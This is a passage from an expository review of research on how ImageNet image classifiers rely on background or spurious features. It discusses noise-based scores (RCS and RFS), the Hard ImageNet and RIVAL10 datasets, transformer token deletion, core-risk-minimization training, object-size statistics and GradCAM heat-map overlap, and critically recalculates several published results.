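For the drake and the ostrich, the surroundings matter more than the bird however the noise is measured. For the coucal (a kind of cuckoo) and the jacamar, the order reverses when both regions receive equal total noise. Equal totals bias the comparison toward the bird, because they concentrate the noise on a smaller area and damage each of its pixels more. The drake is therefore a much safer example of reliance on the background than the coucal.

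### A score for comparing networks

Networks also differ in how well they cope with noise anywhere. Noise on a background feature of three-toed sloths cost an ordinary ResNet-50 64.6 points and a vision transformer only 4.6. This does not show that the transformer ignored the background, because noise on the sloth might have cost it just as little. Singla and colleagues therefore measured two accuracies on the same images:

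- Core accuracy is the accuracy with noise everywhere outside the core region.
- Spurious accuracy is the accuracy with noise on the core region.

Both are averages over classes. A network that relies on the object should have a high core accuracy and a low spurious accuracy. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) divides the gap between them by the largest gap that a network with the same average could have:

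RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a)),

where a is the mean of the two accuracies. The score is 1 when the gap is as wide as possible, 0 when the two accuracies are equal, and negative when noise on the surroundings does more damage. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), an earlier score, uses the same formula.

A ResNet-50 with a core accuracy of 52.02% and a spurious accuracy of 12.12% has a mean accuracy of 32.07%. With that mean, the largest possible gap between the two accuracies is 64.14 percentage points. The actual gap is 39.90 points, or about 0.62 of the maximum.

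ResNet-50 lost 34.6 points from noise on the core region and 7.8 from noise elsewhere, when both were measured on the same photographs and everything outside the core region counted as surroundings. This differed from Singla and Feizi's 2021 result because the method had changed. They had found that noise on core and spurious regions did about equal harm to four ordinary networks, and concluded that the networks did not distinguish between the two, but they had used different photographs for the two measurements, and the masks could overlap.

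The masks are still crude. Each cell of the 7 × 7 grid spans 32 pixels of the image, so an object 56 pixels wide spans less than two cells. Because the masks often missed part of the object, Singla and colleagues dilated them by replacing each pixel with the highest value in the 5 × 5 square around it. They did this 15 times, which widens a mask by 30 pixels on every side. If a mask fitted a 56 × 56 object exactly, dilation would enlarge it to 116 × 116, and the object would fill only 23% of the "core region". Noise on that region would mostly fall on nearby background, so a network that relied on that background would appear to rely on the object. An object 112 pixels square would fill 42% of its region. RCS is therefore least trustworthy for small objects, and it may understate how much networks rely on the objects' surroundings.

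### Forty-two networks compared

Singla and colleagues scored 42 networks. The convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and the vision transformers 0.23. The transformer versions of CLIP scored lowest, averaging 0.13. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38.

The table shows some of the individual networks. Its last column, recalculated from the same figures, counts only the accuracy lost to noise. It is the loss from noise on the core region minus the loss from noise elsewhere, divided by the sum of the two losses.

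| Network | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS | Losses from noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50, mild adversarial training | 91.7% | 84.6% | 56.1% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 91.5% | 90.5% | 71.2% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
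| DeiT-B (transformer) | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The recalculation matters because RCS includes mistakes that have nothing to do with noise. When the mean accuracy is above 50%, RCS equals the difference between the two error rates divided by their sum. DeiT-B mislabels 4.2% of images without noise, 5.4% with noise on the surroundings and 8.4% with noise on the object. The errors made without noise count twice in the sum but cancel in the difference, which pulls the score towards zero. Without them, DeiT-B comes close to ResNet-50, although Wide ResNet-101 stays well ahead of both. CLIP remains at the bottom of the table.

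The drop after adversarial training is also doubtful. Mild adversarial training slightly raised the RCS of both ResNets, and only strong adversarial training lowered it. If RCS is calculated using only the losses from noise, ResNet-50 scores slightly higher after strong adversarial training than after ordinary training, though the smaller ResNet-18 still falls from 0.69 to 0.61.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, avoided noise because it makes pictures unlike those the networks trained on. They ranked the photographs in each class by how strongly the class's spurious features responded, so that otters in water came near the top and otters on land near the bottom. Then they subtracted each network's accuracy on the low-ranked photographs from its accuracy on the high-ranked ones. Among 89 networks, CLIP models had the widest gaps, as in the noise test, but adversarially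 trained networks had the narrowest. This comparison is stronger evidence than the RCS result because it uses real pictures. Networks also tended to have wide gaps for the same classes, and Wang and colleagues infer that the training data influence this bias far more than the training method does.

In some classes the networks did worse on photographs with strong spurious cues. One reason is that a cue for one class can be an even better cue for another.

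The 42-network test has two limitations. All of its images come from ImageNet's training set, so most of the networks had already trained on them, while CLIP had trained on other images. The test also leaves out the 15 classes with five spurious features, because they have no core masks. Networks probably rely most on the surroundings in those classes.

### Removing patches from a vision transformer

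The transformers' low average may have more to do with their training than their design. Singla and colleagues raise this possibility because most of the transformers learned from heavily altered images, and the alterations may have damaged the object. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) later held the design fixed in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, comparing three copies of one transformer, ViT-B/16, with different training. One learned from labels. The other two first learned without labels, DINO by matching the output of a "teacher" network and MAE by filling in missing parts of pictures.

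ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, called tokens. It accepts any number of tokens, so Kang and colleagues could delete one without replacing it. A convolutional network needs the full grid, so removed pixels must be filled in, which can cause errors. With part of the picture masked, a ResNet-50 labelled a panda "soccer ball" and a corgi "doormat".

They deleted each token in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell. Then they compared tokens inside ImageNet's bounding box with those outside. The maximum index divides the largest fall outside the box by the largest fall inside it. The average index does the same with the mean falls. A value above 1 means the tokens outside had more influence. The table gives the averages for the 26,317 images that all three networks labelled correctly, leaving out those where the box covered more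 than 160 tokens.

| Training | Maximum index, all | Boxes of 1–40 tokens | Boxes of 121–160 tokens | Average index, all | Boxes of 1–40 tokens | Boxes of 121–160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

DINO relied least on tokens outside the box by either index. The noise scores are consistent with this, since training without labels raised the transformers' average RCS by 0.10. Changing only how a design is trained can nearly double its maximum index. This weakens the case that transformers inherently rely more on spurious features, but cannot refute it, because deleting tokens does not work on convolutional networks.

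The results for small objects depend on the index. The maximum index is higher for small boxes, which suggests more reliance on the surroundings, while the average index is lower. Token counts explain part of this difference. When the box is small, the maximum outside it is taken over at least 156 tokens and the maximum inside over at most 40, and the largest of many numbers tends to exceed the largest of a few. The average index doesn't have this bias, but it can hide one very influential token among many irrelevant ones. Neither index is enough to determine whether small size increases the use of background.

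Some high values also come from faulty boxes. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred images with high values and found boxes that missed the object, covered only part of it or included unrelated things. In one photograph of rapeseed, the box surrounds a few plants, and in another it surrounds the whole field. A network that used the rest of the field in the first photograph would be scored as relying on spurious features, even though it was using rapeseed. In other images, the influential tokens lay on a watermark or on an athlete beside a small ball, so the high value is probably correct.

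The token test broadly supports the sorting of features. Space bar, hockey puck, volleyball, balance beam and miniskirt are among the 15 classes with five spurious features, and each is also among the ten classes with the highest maximum index for at least one of the three transformers. But ping-pong ball, which ranked first for both DINO and MAE, is not one of the 15. That list is based on the top five features of a single adversarially trained network, and other networks may rely on cues that this one hardly uses.

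The two approaches agree less well on single images. Kang and colleagues ran both on 4,375 images from 20 classes and checked whether each test showed more influence outside the core region than inside it. The results matched for 59.5% to 79.5% of the images, depending on the network and the index. Two unrelated tests would agree half the time if each gave both results equally often, and more often if one result were common, so the lower figure is weak support. Either test is safer for comparing classes or networks than for judging a single image.

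### Training a network to use the core region

Having a mask for nearly every training image also makes it possible to try to change what a network learns. Singla and colleagues had a reason to try, because spurious features seemed to cause more mistakes than they prevented. For each class, they compared the images that the adversarially trained network wrongly assigned to it with those it correctly assigned. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had weaker core features but stronger spurious ones, which suggests that the spurious features caused the mistakes. For example, the network labeled a fireboat against what looks like a cloudy sky "airship". In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features helped distinguish images that belonged to the class from those that didn't.

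Their method, core risk minimization (CoRM), discourages the use of surroundings without forbidding it. Where ordinary training (ERM) uses the images as they are, CoRM minimizes the average error on the same images with noise outside the core region:

minimize over θ: E[ loss( f(x + (1 − c) · z; θ), y ) ].

Here x is the image, y its label, and f the network with weights θ. The core mask c is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, z is random noise, and E is the average over images and noise. The noise vanishes where c = 1, so the object stays intact. If no mask is available, setting c to 1 everywhere reduces the method to ERM.

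Averaging over every possible noise pattern would take too long, so Singla and colleagues tried two approximations. The simpler one draws a single noise pattern for each image. Networks trained on nothing but noisy images adapted to the noise and did worse on clean ones, so random batches stayed clean. The other approximation uses no noise and adds a penalty to the loss,

penalty = ‖(1 − c) · ∇loss‖²,

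where ∇loss measures how much the error changes when each pixel changes slightly. The penalty is large if small changes to the surroundings affect the error, so training pushes the network to become less sensitive to them.

They trained ResNet-50 four times with each method and averaged the results.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
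| ERM | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% | 0.624 |
| Noise outside the core region | 73.74% | 59.23% | 11.49% | 0.692 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06% | 54.37% | 12.37% | 0.633 |
| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% | 0.759 |

The combination raised core accuracy by 11.84 points and lowered spurious accuracy by about 3 points. Accuracy without noise rose by 0.58 points, less than the spread of 0.67 between the ERM runs, so the combination probably did not reduce it. The networks trained without the usual random cropping because the masks fitted only one fixed crop of each photograph. This helps explain why all four accuracies are lower than a ResNet-50's usual accuracy.

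It is harder to judge how much more the network came to rely on the object, because the training noise and the test noise were of the same kind and in nearly the same place. A network could learn to classify images correctly despite noisy surroundings and still use the surroundings when they are clean. Training with the gradient penalty alone, which involved no noise, raised RCS by only 0.009, well within the variation between runs. A test on real photographs of objects in unusual settings would have been more convincing.

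CoRM also depends on its initial masks. Fifteen classes, including snorkel and ski, have no core feature, so the sorted features supply no core mask for them. For these classes, the method would reduce to ERM unless someone outlined the objects by hand, as Moayeri and colleagues later arranged.

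## How much of the image the object fills

Several of the fifteen classes whose five leading features were all spurious are small or thin objects, such as "hockey puck", "ski" and "snorkel". How unusual this is depends on how large objects are in the rest of ImageNet. Published figures for how much of the picture the object fills range from just under a third to about half.

### ImageNet and everyday scenes

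Objects in ImageNet tend to fill a large part of the picture. Fatima and colleagues put the average box at about half the picture's area. Singh and Davis (2018), in *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection*, report a median linear scale (the square root of the object's share of the area) of 0.554 for ImageNet. They report 0.106 for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes used to train programs to locate and name objects. The median object therefore fills about 31% of the picture in ImageNet and 1% in COCO. In a picture 224 pixels wide, these objects would be squares 124 and 24 pixels a side. Ninety percent of COCO's objects have a linear scale below 0.472, which is less than ImageNet's median, and the smallest tenth are below 0.024, or about five pixels.

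COCO's objects are smaller partly because its annotators marked more of them. In a photograph of a dinner table, for example, they could mark every fork and glass. According to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the average picture has 7.7 marked objects from 3.5 categories. ImageNet's boxes mark only the object the label names, which is often the photographer's main subject.

Two other measurements of ImageNet fall between Singh and Davis's 31% and Fatima and colleagues' one half. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the object occupies 35.8% of the image in the average class. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes re-annotating the validation photographs with 96,051 tight boxes, which cover 33% of the image on average.

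| Source | Collection | Statistic | Object share (box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatima and colleagues | ImageNet | Mean | About 50% |
| Russakovsky and colleagues | ImageNet | Mean for the average class | 35.8% |
| *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* | ImageNet, new boxes | Mean over boxes | 33% |
| Singh and Davis | ImageNet | Median over objects | 31% |
| Singh and Davis | COCO | Median over objects | 1% |

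Some of the spread comes from mixing means and medians. In *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), a comparison of box sizes shows that the linear scales of boxes from the ImageNet competition are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. If the spread were perfectly even, the median linear scale would be 0.5 and the median object share 25%. The mean share would be higher, because squaring gives the largest boxes extra weight:

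mean share = ∫₀¹ s² ds = 1/3.

Whether the average is taken over boxes or photographs probably matters more. If one photograph shows a single dog whose box covers 60% of the picture, and another shows four dogs whose boxes cover 10% each, the average over the five boxes is 20%. Adding up the boxes in each photograph first gives an average of 50% over the two photographs. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs originally had 64,058 boxes, so photographs of groups pull down any average over boxes. Counting by photograph gives a figure near one half. For example, the object's box covered more than half the picture in 47% of Zhu and colleagues' annotated training photographs.

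Objects fill less of the image when measured by outline than by bounding box. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Localization Map*, traced the labelled object in 44,271 validation photographs. The object filled less than half the image in most of them and nearly all of it in about 400. *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) introduced a second set of outlines, ImageNet-S, for 919 of the 1,000 classes, omitting classes such as "bookshop" and "valley", which have no object to trace. Most objects in ImageNet-S are also relatively small.

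Photographs with very small objects are a minority. In *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping*, Saranrittichai, Munoz and colleagues (2023) found that the object takes up no more than 20% of the picture in 2,334 of 12,419 ImageNet-S validation images, or 19%.

Object size also varies widely between classes. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the object occupies 24.1% of the image on average in the 537 classes with the smallest objects, which implies an average of about 49% for the other 463. When the competition's organizers chose classes for a separate task, finding every object in a scene, they discarded those whose object filled more than half the image on average, such as "T-shirt", "spiderweb" and "manhole cover". Small core regions are therefore typical of only some ImageNet classes.

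The average share of the image that a class of object fills depends on the photographers as well as on the object. Half of ImageNet's bird boxes cover more than 40% of the picture, according to *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (2021). In iNat2017, a collection of wildlife photographs, half of the bird boxes cover less than 7%. These shares correspond to linear scales of 0.63 and 0.26. The species differ somewhat between the two collections, but most of a gap this large must come from how close the photographers got and how they cropped their pictures.

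### Outlining the fifteen classes

Moayeri and colleagues had the objects in the fifteen classes outlined by hand because Salient ImageNet has no core masks for them. Their dataset, Hard ImageNet, has outlines for 19,097 training photographs and all 750 validation photographs, fifty per class. The classes were chosen without regard to object size.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk drew the outlines. To qualify, they had to outline one photograph from each class and score at least 0.65 against reference outlines on intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the outlines don't overlap. During the main work, one validation photograph in ten and one training photograph in twenty was a hidden test with a known answer. Workers averaged an IoU of 0.76 on these tests. Moayeri and colleagues removed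 workers who did very badly and had their pictures outlined again.

Five workers outlined each validation photograph, and a pixel counted as part of the object if most of them had included it. Most of the individual outlines agreed well with the combined one, but a few hardly overlapped with it, so the vote corrected some mistakes. No similar vote corrected the training outlines, so they are probably less accurate.

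The size of the outline error behind an IoU of 0.76 depends on the object's shape. For an object 56 pixels square, an outline four pixels too wide on every side gives an IoU of 0.77. For a ski 100 pixels long and 8 wide, an outline one pixel too wide on every side gives 0.78. Either error overstates the object's area by about 30%, which is enough to turn an object share of 3% into 4%, but not to make a small object look like a large one.

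Much as in *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri and colleagues also ranked the training photographs in each class by the strength of their spurious cues, averaging each photograph's ranks on the class's five spurious features. Taking equal numbers from the top and bottom of each ranking gives a set of photographs in which the surroundings predict the label much less reliably.

### Smaller and further from the middle

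Moayeri and colleagues compared Hard ImageNet with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs introduced in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022). Its images come from twenty ImageNet classes, merged in pairs to match the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a widely used set of tiny images: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Workers outlined each object and up to 18 attributes, such as beaks, wheels and wings. Their average IoU on the hidden tests was 0.745, close to the figure for Hard ImageNet. The two sets of outlines are therefore similar in quality, so careless drawing is unlikely to explain a large difference between them.

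The objects in Hard ImageNet fill substantially less of the picture than those in RIVAL10. Moayeri and colleagues plot the share of the picture that objects fill but don't give the values. They also averaged the object outlines within each class and found that RIVAL10's objects cluster in the middle of the picture, while many of Hard ImageNet's do not. Objects in ImageNet are usually in the middle, and the outlines in ImageNet-S, COCO and Open Images show the same tendency.

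An object's position matters because the standard test crop keeps only a central square, which is 57% of the area of a 500 × 375 photograph. If the whole object is inside that square, its share of the image is multiplied by 1.74, but if the crop removes 43% of the object's pixels, its share stays the same.

RIVAL10's objects mostly benefit from the crop, and none loses more than a quarter of its area. In Hard ImageNet the average share rises only slightly, which suggests that the crop cuts away much of many objects. Some objects vanish completely. In a 500 × 375 photograph, the crop removes any hockey puck that lies within 86 pixels of the left or right edge, but the picture keeps the label "hockey puck". Accuracy on such a picture measures only the network's use of context, such as the ice, the sticks and the players.

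Cropping during training can have the same effect. The random resizing and cropping used by Kaiming He and colleagues could keep as little as 16% of a 4:3 photograph. The crop will nearly always include part of a dog that fills half the photograph, but it will often miss a puck, and the network then learns from an image of bare ice labelled "hockey puck". This puts small objects at a disadvantage unrelated to how hard they are to see, though no published count shows how often it happened in the fifteen classes.

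### Small things, thin shapes and larger companions

Some of the fifteen objects are small. A hockey puck or a swimming cap takes up little of any picture that also shows the person using it. Others, such as the ski and the space bar, are long and thin. A ski twenty times as long as it is wide covers about a tenth of a square picture when laid along the diagonal, and moving the camera closer would only cut off the ends.

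Snorkels and balance beams usually appear with something much larger. Most photographs labelled "balance beam" show a gymnast in the middle, with the beam running along the bottom. The space bar similarly appears with other keys, which fill more of the picture and have letters on them, while the bar is a plain strip near the edge.

In these classes, the object's small size is hard to separate from the strength of the spurious cue. The balance beam fills little of the image because the gymnast takes up so much of it, and the gymnast is also the spurious cue that predicts the label. Moving the camera closer to the beam would enlarge the core region and push the gymnast out of the frame, so comparing close and distant photographs would vary both object size and the spurious cue.

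Three of the fifteen classes don't fit the pattern. Howler monkeys and baseball players are relatively large and central. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the dense leaves and branches around the monkeys, and the uniform green grass and brown dirt around the players, are unusually easy to recognize. The monkey photographs with the strongest spurious cues were also all taken from below, with trees and sky behind the animal. Patios are not central, but they take up a lot of space. The likely cue is the furniture, which has a more definite shape than the paving under it.

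These explanations are guesses made after the fact, and Moayeri and colleagues present the first two as conjecture. Still, the exceptions show that a class can have very strong spurious cues even when its object isn't small. Conversely, the ping-pong ball is tiny in most of its photographs, but at least one of its five leading features was core, so it is not among the fifteen.

In two of RIVAL10's classes, birds and ships, networks were often more sensitive to noise on the background than on the object. The dataset's finches are smaller than its other objects, and Moayeri and colleagues take the bird result as further evidence that small size leads to greater use of the background. They do not say that the ships are small. Ships nearly always have water around them, so a strong cue may be enough on its own, as with the howler monkeys.

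### From fifteen classes to a thousand

Moayeri and colleagues started from classes with strong spurious cues and found that their objects tend to be small. Testing the converse, that classes with small objects tend to have strong spurious cues, would require counting all the small-object classes, including those that were never flagged. If 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had small objects, including the twelve of Hard ImageNet's fifteen classes that fit the pattern, then 6% of small-object classes would have been flagged, against 0.4% of the rest. Small-object classes would be sixteen times as likely to be flagged, but 94% of them would not have been. The figure of 200 is invented, but any plausible number leads to a similar conclusion because only fifteen classes were flagged.

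Using RIVAL10 also exaggerates the contrast. Cars, dogs and horses are easy to photograph large and centered, so the comparison is between some of the hardest ImageNet objects to photograph this way and some of the easiest. A random sample of the other 985 classes would have been a fairer baseline.

Fatima and colleagues avoided both problems by scoring every class. A class's size score is the average share of the image that the object's bounding box fills. Its center score measures how close the objects are to the middle of their images. Balance beam and volleyball, both Hard ImageNet classes, are among the extreme cases.

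To measure how much the backgrounds reveal about the objects, they removed the objects from the images. The program Segment Anything traced the object inside each box, and another program, LaMa, filled the hole with generated background. They then recorded how often a classifier still gave the original label. Across classes, this accuracy had a weak negative correlation with both scores, so classifiers were somewhat more likely to give the original label in classes where the object is usually small or off-center.

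A weak correlation allows many exceptions. A coefficient of −0.3, for example, would mean that differences in size account for 9% of the variation between classes. Size may matter far less than how distinctive a class's setting is.

Part of the correlation could also be an artifact, because painting out a small object leaves more of the real background visible, as in Zhu and colleagues' test. Missing boxes are another problem, as they were for Sehwag and colleagues. Fatima and colleagues checked for them by running a separate object finder on the validation photographs. Its boxes matched ImageNet's with an average IoU of 0.87, but the average was below 0.8 in 139 classes. If annotators missed small objects more often than large ones, which seems likely in crowded pictures, some of the accuracy in small-object classes came from objects that had not been painted out.

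Classes also differ in shape, texture, setting and how people photograph them, so even a strong correlation would not show that size is the cause. It also would not show how much a network relies on the background when a small object is clearly visible.

The relationship can be much stronger when it is measured on single pictures. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested ten networks on object retrieval, which means searching a collection for other pictures of the object in a given photograph. When everything except the object was removed, the networks kept 4–33% of their original performance for the smallest third of objects and 47–98% for the largest third, depending on the network. The rank correlation between an object's area and the performance retained without context averaged 0.56 and was positive for all ten networks.

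Retrieval is a different task from choosing among 1,000 labels, and the test removed the context instead of the object. The result therefore combines two effects that the painted-out pictures separate. A small object shown alone lacks its helpful setting, but it also gives the network very few pixels, so it might have been hard to match even if the network had never used the setting.

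## Whether classifiers use the object when it is small

Classifiers can often correctly label images from Hard ImageNet's fifteen classes even after the object has been painted out. Moayeri and colleagues used the hand-drawn object outlines in three separate tests. They removed the object in one, added noise to it in another, and in the third compared its outline with a heat map of the image areas that influenced the label. They tested a ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small, a vision transformer of about the same size, and repeated the tests on RIVAL10, whose objects are larger and more central.

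Moayeri and colleagues first tested both networks "off the shelf", with all 1,000 ImageNet labels as possible outputs. For this test, they treated RIVAL10's ten categories as the twenty ImageNet classes they came from and called the set RIVAL20. They also gave each network a new last layer whose possible outputs were only the classes of one dataset.

### Removing the object

In the first version, the pixels inside the object's outline are grayed, which removes the object but leaves its silhouette. In the second, the whole bounding box is grayed, which removes the silhouette too. In the third, a piece of neighbouring background covers the box, repeated if the piece is too small to fill the box. If a picture shows several volleyballs, each has its own box, which preserves as much of the background as possible.

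The off-the-shelf DeiT gave the original label to more than half of the Hard ImageNet photographs in all three versions, several times its rate on RIVAL20. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of four other off-the-shelf networks: two transformers (Swin and ConViT) and two convolutional networks (DenseNet-161 and VGG16).

| Network | Photographs | Object visible | Object gray | Box gray | Neighbouring tile |
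|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Hard ImageNet | 80.59 | 61.19 | 59.97 | 59.30 |
| Swin | RIVAL20 | 86.96 | 30.13 | 25.18 | 18.50 |
| ConViT | Hard ImageNet | 79.92 | 60.11 | 59.97 | 55.93 |
| ConViT | RIVAL20 | 85.74 | 21.64 | 25.28 | 16.68 |
| DenseNet-161 | Hard ImageNet | 57.68 | 37.06 | 30.05 | 29.65 |
| DenseNet-161 | RIVAL20 | 78.67 | 7.58 | 3.03 | 2.73 |
| VGG16 | Hard ImageNet | 71.83 | 46.63 | 41.37 | 42.86 |
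| VGG16 | RIVAL20 | 76.74 | 6.88 | 3.03 | 3.44 |

When the object was grayed out, VGG16 kept 65% of its original accuracy on Hard ImageNet, compared with 9% on RIVAL20. The object's silhouette accounts for little of the remaining accuracy on Hard ImageNet, because graying out the whole box around the object, which also hides the silhouette, lowered accuracy by only another five points.

Object size affects the comparison in two ways. Removing a small object leaves more of the scene, as in Zhu and colleagues' test, and this favours Hard ImageNet. A large gray hole can also cause mistakes by itself, as with the masked panda that a ResNet-50 labelled "soccer ball". RIVAL20's holes are larger, so some of the accuracy lost there may come from the hole rather than the missing object. However, the contrast between the datasets remains when the box is covered with background instead of gray. Neither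 effect can explain why VGG16 still labels over 40% of the Hard ImageNet photographs correctly, when guessing would give 0.1%.

A more basic objection is that an ImageNet classifier has no label for "absent". For a picture of ice, sticks and players but no puck, "hockey puck" may be the best of the 1,000 labels. Moayeri and colleagues accept that it may be unreasonable to blame a network for this, so they also measured the average probability of the original label, which can fall even when the network's answer stays the same. This probability also fell much less on Hard ImageNet than on RIVAL10. That only partly answers the objection, because the 1,000 probabilities must add up to 1 even when no label fits the image well.

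Neuhaus and colleagues avoided both gray holes and the forced choice by using real photographs of spurious features without the class object, such as the feeder without a hummingbird. Their score is the chance that a network gives a higher probability for the class to a randomly chosen test photograph of that class than to one of these photographs. A network unaffected by the cue would score 1. They found that spurious features heavily influenced every network trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet. Their test does not compare small objects with large ones, but it shows that networks respond to the cue alone even in unedited photographs.

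### Adding noise to the object or the background

Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), which Moayeri and colleagues introduced with RIVAL10, has the same formula as RCS but uses hand-drawn outlines instead of soft masks. It is the accuracy with noise on the background minus the accuracy with noise on the object, divided by the largest gap possible given the mean of the two accuracies. A negative score again means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

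The table gives RFS for the same four networks, with noise of standard deviation 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The last two columns are for the heat-map test below.

| Network | RFS, Hard ImageNet | RFS, RIVAL20 | Heat-map overlap, Hard ImageNet | Heat-map overlap, RIVAL20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | −0.01 | 0.44 | 4.28% | 6.64% |
| ConViT | −0.12 | 0.31 | 22.37% | 35.89% |
| DenseNet-161 | −0.26 | 0.40 | 18.10% | 43.95% |
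| VGG16 | −0.53 | 0.80 | 16.80% | 30.08% |

All four scores are positive on RIVAL20 and negative on Hard ImageNet, though Swin's is close to zero. Some of this difference comes from the relative sizes of the object and the background. Setpal and Liu (2026) report in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* that Hard ImageNet's objects fill 13.96% of the picture on average. With the same noise on every pixel, the background of such a picture has about six times as many noisy pixels as the object.

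Moayeri and colleagues therefore also ran a version with equal total noise in both regions. Total noise here is the square root of the summed squares, so for N pixels it is proportional to the noise per pixel times √N. If the object fills 13.96% of the picture, each of its pixels receives about 2.5 times as much noise as a background pixel. If it fills 1%, the factor is about ten, which could hide a hockey puck while barely changing the ice around it. Like Singla and Feizi's test with equal totals, this version is biased toward finding that the classifier uses the object.

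With equal total noise, the gap between the datasets nearly vanished for the networks with new last layers at low noise levels. In the other comparisons, Moayeri and colleagues still found much lower scores on Hard ImageNet. These remaining gaps are the stronger evidence, because the noise was more concentrated on Hard ImageNet's smaller objects, which should have raised the scores there.

RFS is also hard to compare between networks that differ in their robustness to noise. Suppose a fragile network correctly classifies 5% of pictures with noise on the background and 16% with noise on the object. Its RFS is −0.52. A more robust network with accuracies of 60% and 71% has the same 11-point gap but an RFS of only −0.16. VGG16 has the highest RFS on RIVAL20 and the lowest on Hard ImageNet. A network that is very sensitive to noise would show this pattern if noise simply did more damage when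 it covered the larger region.

### Comparing heat maps with outlines

GradCAM draws a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed to its label. Each feature in the last convolutional layer is a grid of values, and GradCAM computes how much the class score changes, on average, when a value in the grid rises. It multiplies the grid by that number, adds up the results for all the features, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Moayeri and colleagues kept the pixels with at least half the maximum value and calculated their intersection over union (IoU) with the area inside the object's outline.

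The overlap was lower on Hard ImageNet for every network. In the photographs with the lowest overlap, the heat maps highlighted a gymnast instead of the balance beam, dogs instead of the sled, a stick and ice instead of the puck, legs instead of the miniskirt, and the other keys instead of the space bar.

Object size itself strongly affects IoU here. ResNet-50's last grid has 7 × 7 cells, each spanning 32 × 32 pixels, or about 2% of the image. An object that fills 1% of the image, about 502 pixels, can lie entirely within one cell. If the heat map marks exactly that cell, the IoU is 502/1,024, or 0.49. If it marks a block of four cells containing the object, the IoU is 0.12. An 84 × 84 object inside a block of nine cells can reach 0.77. These figures are only illustrative, since stretching the grid also smooths it and the marked area need not follow the cell borders. Still, a network that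 relied entirely on a tiny object could get a low IoU.

IoU would penalize small objects even on a fine grid. *Boundary IoU* (2021) describes an experiment in which widening or narrowing outlines by a fixed number of pixels lowered IoU far more for small objects than for large ones. In a 224-pixel image, an outline three pixels too wide on every side gives an IoU of 0.90 for an object 112 pixels square, but only 0.62 for a square one that fills 1% of the image.

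Other scores have different biases. In the RIVAL10 study, Moayeri and colleagues also kept the hottest pixels that together held 75% of the total heat, and measured how much of the object they covered. This score favours small objects, because a broad patch of heat can cover a small bird completely even if most of the heat lies on the branches. Birds and ships, which did badly in the noise test, scored well on this measure. *Attention IoU* (2025) proposes an overlap score that needs no cut-off and stays the same if both maps grow or shrink together. It would remove IoU's own bias but not the bias caused by the coarse grid, which prevents the heat map from shrinking along with the object.

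The heat map may also fail to match the network's decision. Setpal and Liu point out that GradCAM's values do not generally add up to the class score, and that a map can mislead even if its values do add up. If a region raises the scores of all 1,000 classes by 3, the softmax probabilities do not change, but the region appears as evidence on every class's map. Their alternative, ContrastiveCAM, subtracts one class's map from another's, which cancels any contribution the two classes share.

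They then measured the share of the map's total absolute value that lay outside the object. For a fine-tuned ResNet-50, the share was 68.53% on Hard ImageNet, against 31.83% for a pretrained one on ImageNet-BG, a set of photographs with replaced backgrounds. But the background covers about 86% of the average Hard ImageNet picture, so the object contributes roughly, by this calculation, almost three times as much as the background per unit of area. The network does use the object, but the background contributes more in total because it covers much more of the picture.

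### Convolutional networks and transformers

Whether transformers or convolutional networks rely more on the background depends on the test. In the ablation test, the transformers relied on it more. With the object gray, Swin and ConViT kept about three quarters of their accuracy on Hard ImageNet, while DenseNet-161 and VGG16 kept just under two thirds. In the noise test on the same photographs, the transformers relied on the background less, with RFS scores closer to zero. In the heat maps, ConViT relied on it least and Swin most.

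The ablation result may partly reflect how well each design handles damaged pictures. Blanked-out pixels skew predictions, so *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) recommends deleting a transformer's tokens instead, as Kang and colleagues later did. Moayeri and colleagues gave both kinds of network the same partly grayed-out pictures. If the gray disrupted the convolutional networks' predictions more, those networks would seem to rely less on the background than they do.

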